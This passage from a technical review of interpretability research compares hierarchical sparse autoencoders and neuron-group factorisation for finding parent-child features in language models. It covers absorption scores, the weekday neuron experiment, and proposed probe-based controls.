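| Matryoshka SAE | Lower, about the same as Tree SAE | Worse than Tree SAE | Latents overlap less in meaning |
| Matching-pursuit SAE | Higher | Best of those compared on GPT-2 | Latents harder to interpret |

The language experiment compared the eight strongest latents for a sentence with the eight strongest for its translation. Between English and French, an average of 8.4 latents out of a possible 16 differed in the hierarchical SAE, compared with 9.8 in the standard one. The reduction was 14–20% across the six language pairs. This shows less duplication across languages, but it doesn't test for separate parent and child features.

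The absorption scores all use first letters, as in Chanin and colleagues' experiments. An SAE that keeps "starts with S" intact may well keep "animal" intact too, but nobody has shown that here. "Less absorption" also refers only to the kind in which a child's latent stops its parent's latent from firing. By Zhang, Yuan and colleagues' argument, Matryoshka training may make the other kind, in which the SAE drops the child's own part, more common. If the first latent already covers the parent, adding the child's own part removes an error of α² but adds a penalty of λ, so the SAE drops that part whenever λ exceeds α². With two children and α = 0.5, the value of λ above which this happens falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

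Success on toy data does not guarantee success on a language model. Matching-pursuit SAEs recovered the structure of an artificial hierarchy when Matryoshka SAEs could not fully reconstruct the data. On GPT-2, however, matching-pursuit SAEs did worse than ordinary Top-K SAEs on both absorption and splitting.

### What counts as a parent-child pair

Earlier work identified parent-child pairs of latents by *activation coverage*, the share of a child latent's activations during which the supposed parent is also active. Cao, Nhat and colleagues found that full coverage can link unrelated concepts. One latent had no clear meaning but fired on about 20% of all tokens, so it counted as the "parent" of many others. Another responded to words for times, such as "today" and "morning", but also activated weakly on "Republican" and "Democrat", so a latent for those political words looked like its child.

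In their stricter test, they also train a linear probe to recognise the tokens that activate the child, and require the output vectors of both latents to be among the five closest to the probe's direction. Many more pairs passed in Tree SAEs than in the other designs. But Tree SAEs had an advantage, because their architecture guarantees full coverage and their training loss pushes parents towards the probe's direction. According to the researchers' own analysis, that loss has a second kind of solution, in which the supposed parent learns the child concept.

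The examples also suggest that a parent latent often represents a topic or a context. In the hierarchical SAE, a "marriage" latent had children for divorce and engagement, which are related to marriage but are not kinds of marriage. An "airports" latent had one child for US airports, which are a kind of airport, and another for the word "airport" itself.

### Groups of neurons for the days of the week

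In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) look for hierarchies without training an SAE. They factorise the matrix A of neuron activations from a model's MLP layers, which process each token separately, as A ≈ ZY. Each column of Z is a small group of neurons that tend to activate together, and Y, which has no negative entries, gives how strongly each group contributes to the activations for each token. Factorising Z again with fewer columns merges specific groups into more general ones.

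They tested whether a merged group has the effects of the groups below it. They amplified each group in turn, collected the ten output tokens that each child group raised most, and checked how many were among the parent's top 50. The average was 0.46 in Llama 3.1 8B, against 0.05 for randomly matched groups, and 0.37 in Gemma 2 2B, against 0.00. The sentences came mostly from relations between wholes and parts, such as a car and its tyres, so the test provides little evidence about is-a hierarchies.

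The overlap is also weak evidence for a separate parent feature, because the method derives each parent from its children. A plain average of several groups would raise many of the same tokens. The random groups are not related in this way, so they are an easy baseline to beat.

The same paper's experiment with weekdays is more convincing. In GPT-2 Large, the groups for the seven days shared some neurons, and each day also had neurons of its own. The researchers amplified the shared neurons and each day's own neurons separately on the prompt "I think that". The shared neurons raised the scores of all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0. A day's own neurons raised that day's score by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered nearly all the others, with small exceptions such as Saturday's neurons, which also favoured "Sunday".

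This is close to what the shared-part account predicts, and the two parts affect the output differently. But the researchers chose the common neurons using all seven days. If they had found them from five days and then used them to raise the scores of the other two, the experiment would also have passed a version of the unseen-child test. The days of the week are also an unusually tidy set, with only seven members, which people use in nearly the same sentences.

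### How an SAE can lose a parent or invent one

A missing "animal" latent is weak evidence that the model has no representation of "animal", since the sparsity penalty can remove the parent latent even when the model's representation of every animal includes the parent feature. Another SAE trained on the same model might have an "animal" latent. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues cite earlier findings that independently trained SAEs decompose the same hidden states inconsistently.

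An SAE designed for hierarchies can make the opposite mistake and learn a parent feature where none exists. Suppose that the animals share nothing, so that dog = e1, cat = e2 and horse = e3, and that a hierarchical SAE has only one top-level latent for all three. If this latent's vector is e1, it does not fire for "cat" or "horse", so none of its child latents can fire for them either and the SAE cannot reproduce them. If its vector is (e1 + e2 + e3)/√3, it fires for all three, and three child latents can add the remainder exactly. Training would therefore favour an "animal" latent that represents only the average of the three vectors.

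A useful control would be to train the same architecture on artificial data in which the concepts are as frequent as before but share no parts. If the SAE still produces a tree, the tree it finds in a language model is weak evidence about the model itself.

### Checking an SAE with a supervised probe

If an SAE has no latent for "animal", a supervised linear probe on the same hidden states can often show whether the SAE is the reason. A ReLU latent fires when w·h + b is above zero, which is the rule a linear probe uses. If the probe detects "animal" well, an SAE could have had a latent that did too, and that latent is missing because of how the SAE was trained.

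Suppose the probe passes the unseen-child test, with near-miss negatives such as plants, but the SAE has no "animal" latent or has one that does not fire on dogs. The parent is then decodable, but the SAE obscures it. A researcher can look for it in the output vectors of the latents for individual animals, as with "short". If the probe fails, the missing latent is stronger evidence against a separate parent feature, though still not conclusive.

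When the SAE has an "animal" latent, the probe can help check whether that latent only summarises individual animals. Ordinary text includes every common animal, so the latent of an SAE trained on it can fire on all of them without having generalised to any. If the probe fails the unseen-child test, the latent may be only an average of those animals.

The test should use the hidden states rather than the SAE's activations. If "dog", "cat" and "horse" each have a separate latent, a probe trained on the activations for "dog" and "cat" learns nothing about the latent for "horse", so it would fail on "horse" even if all three hidden states contained the same part p.

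A researcher could test whether the model uses the parent direction by repeating the "short" experiment with animals. They would switch off the "dog" latent, then do so again after removing the "animal" probe's direction from the latent's output vector. If only the first version stops the model from classifying dogs as animals, the model was using a parent direction that the SAE had hidden.
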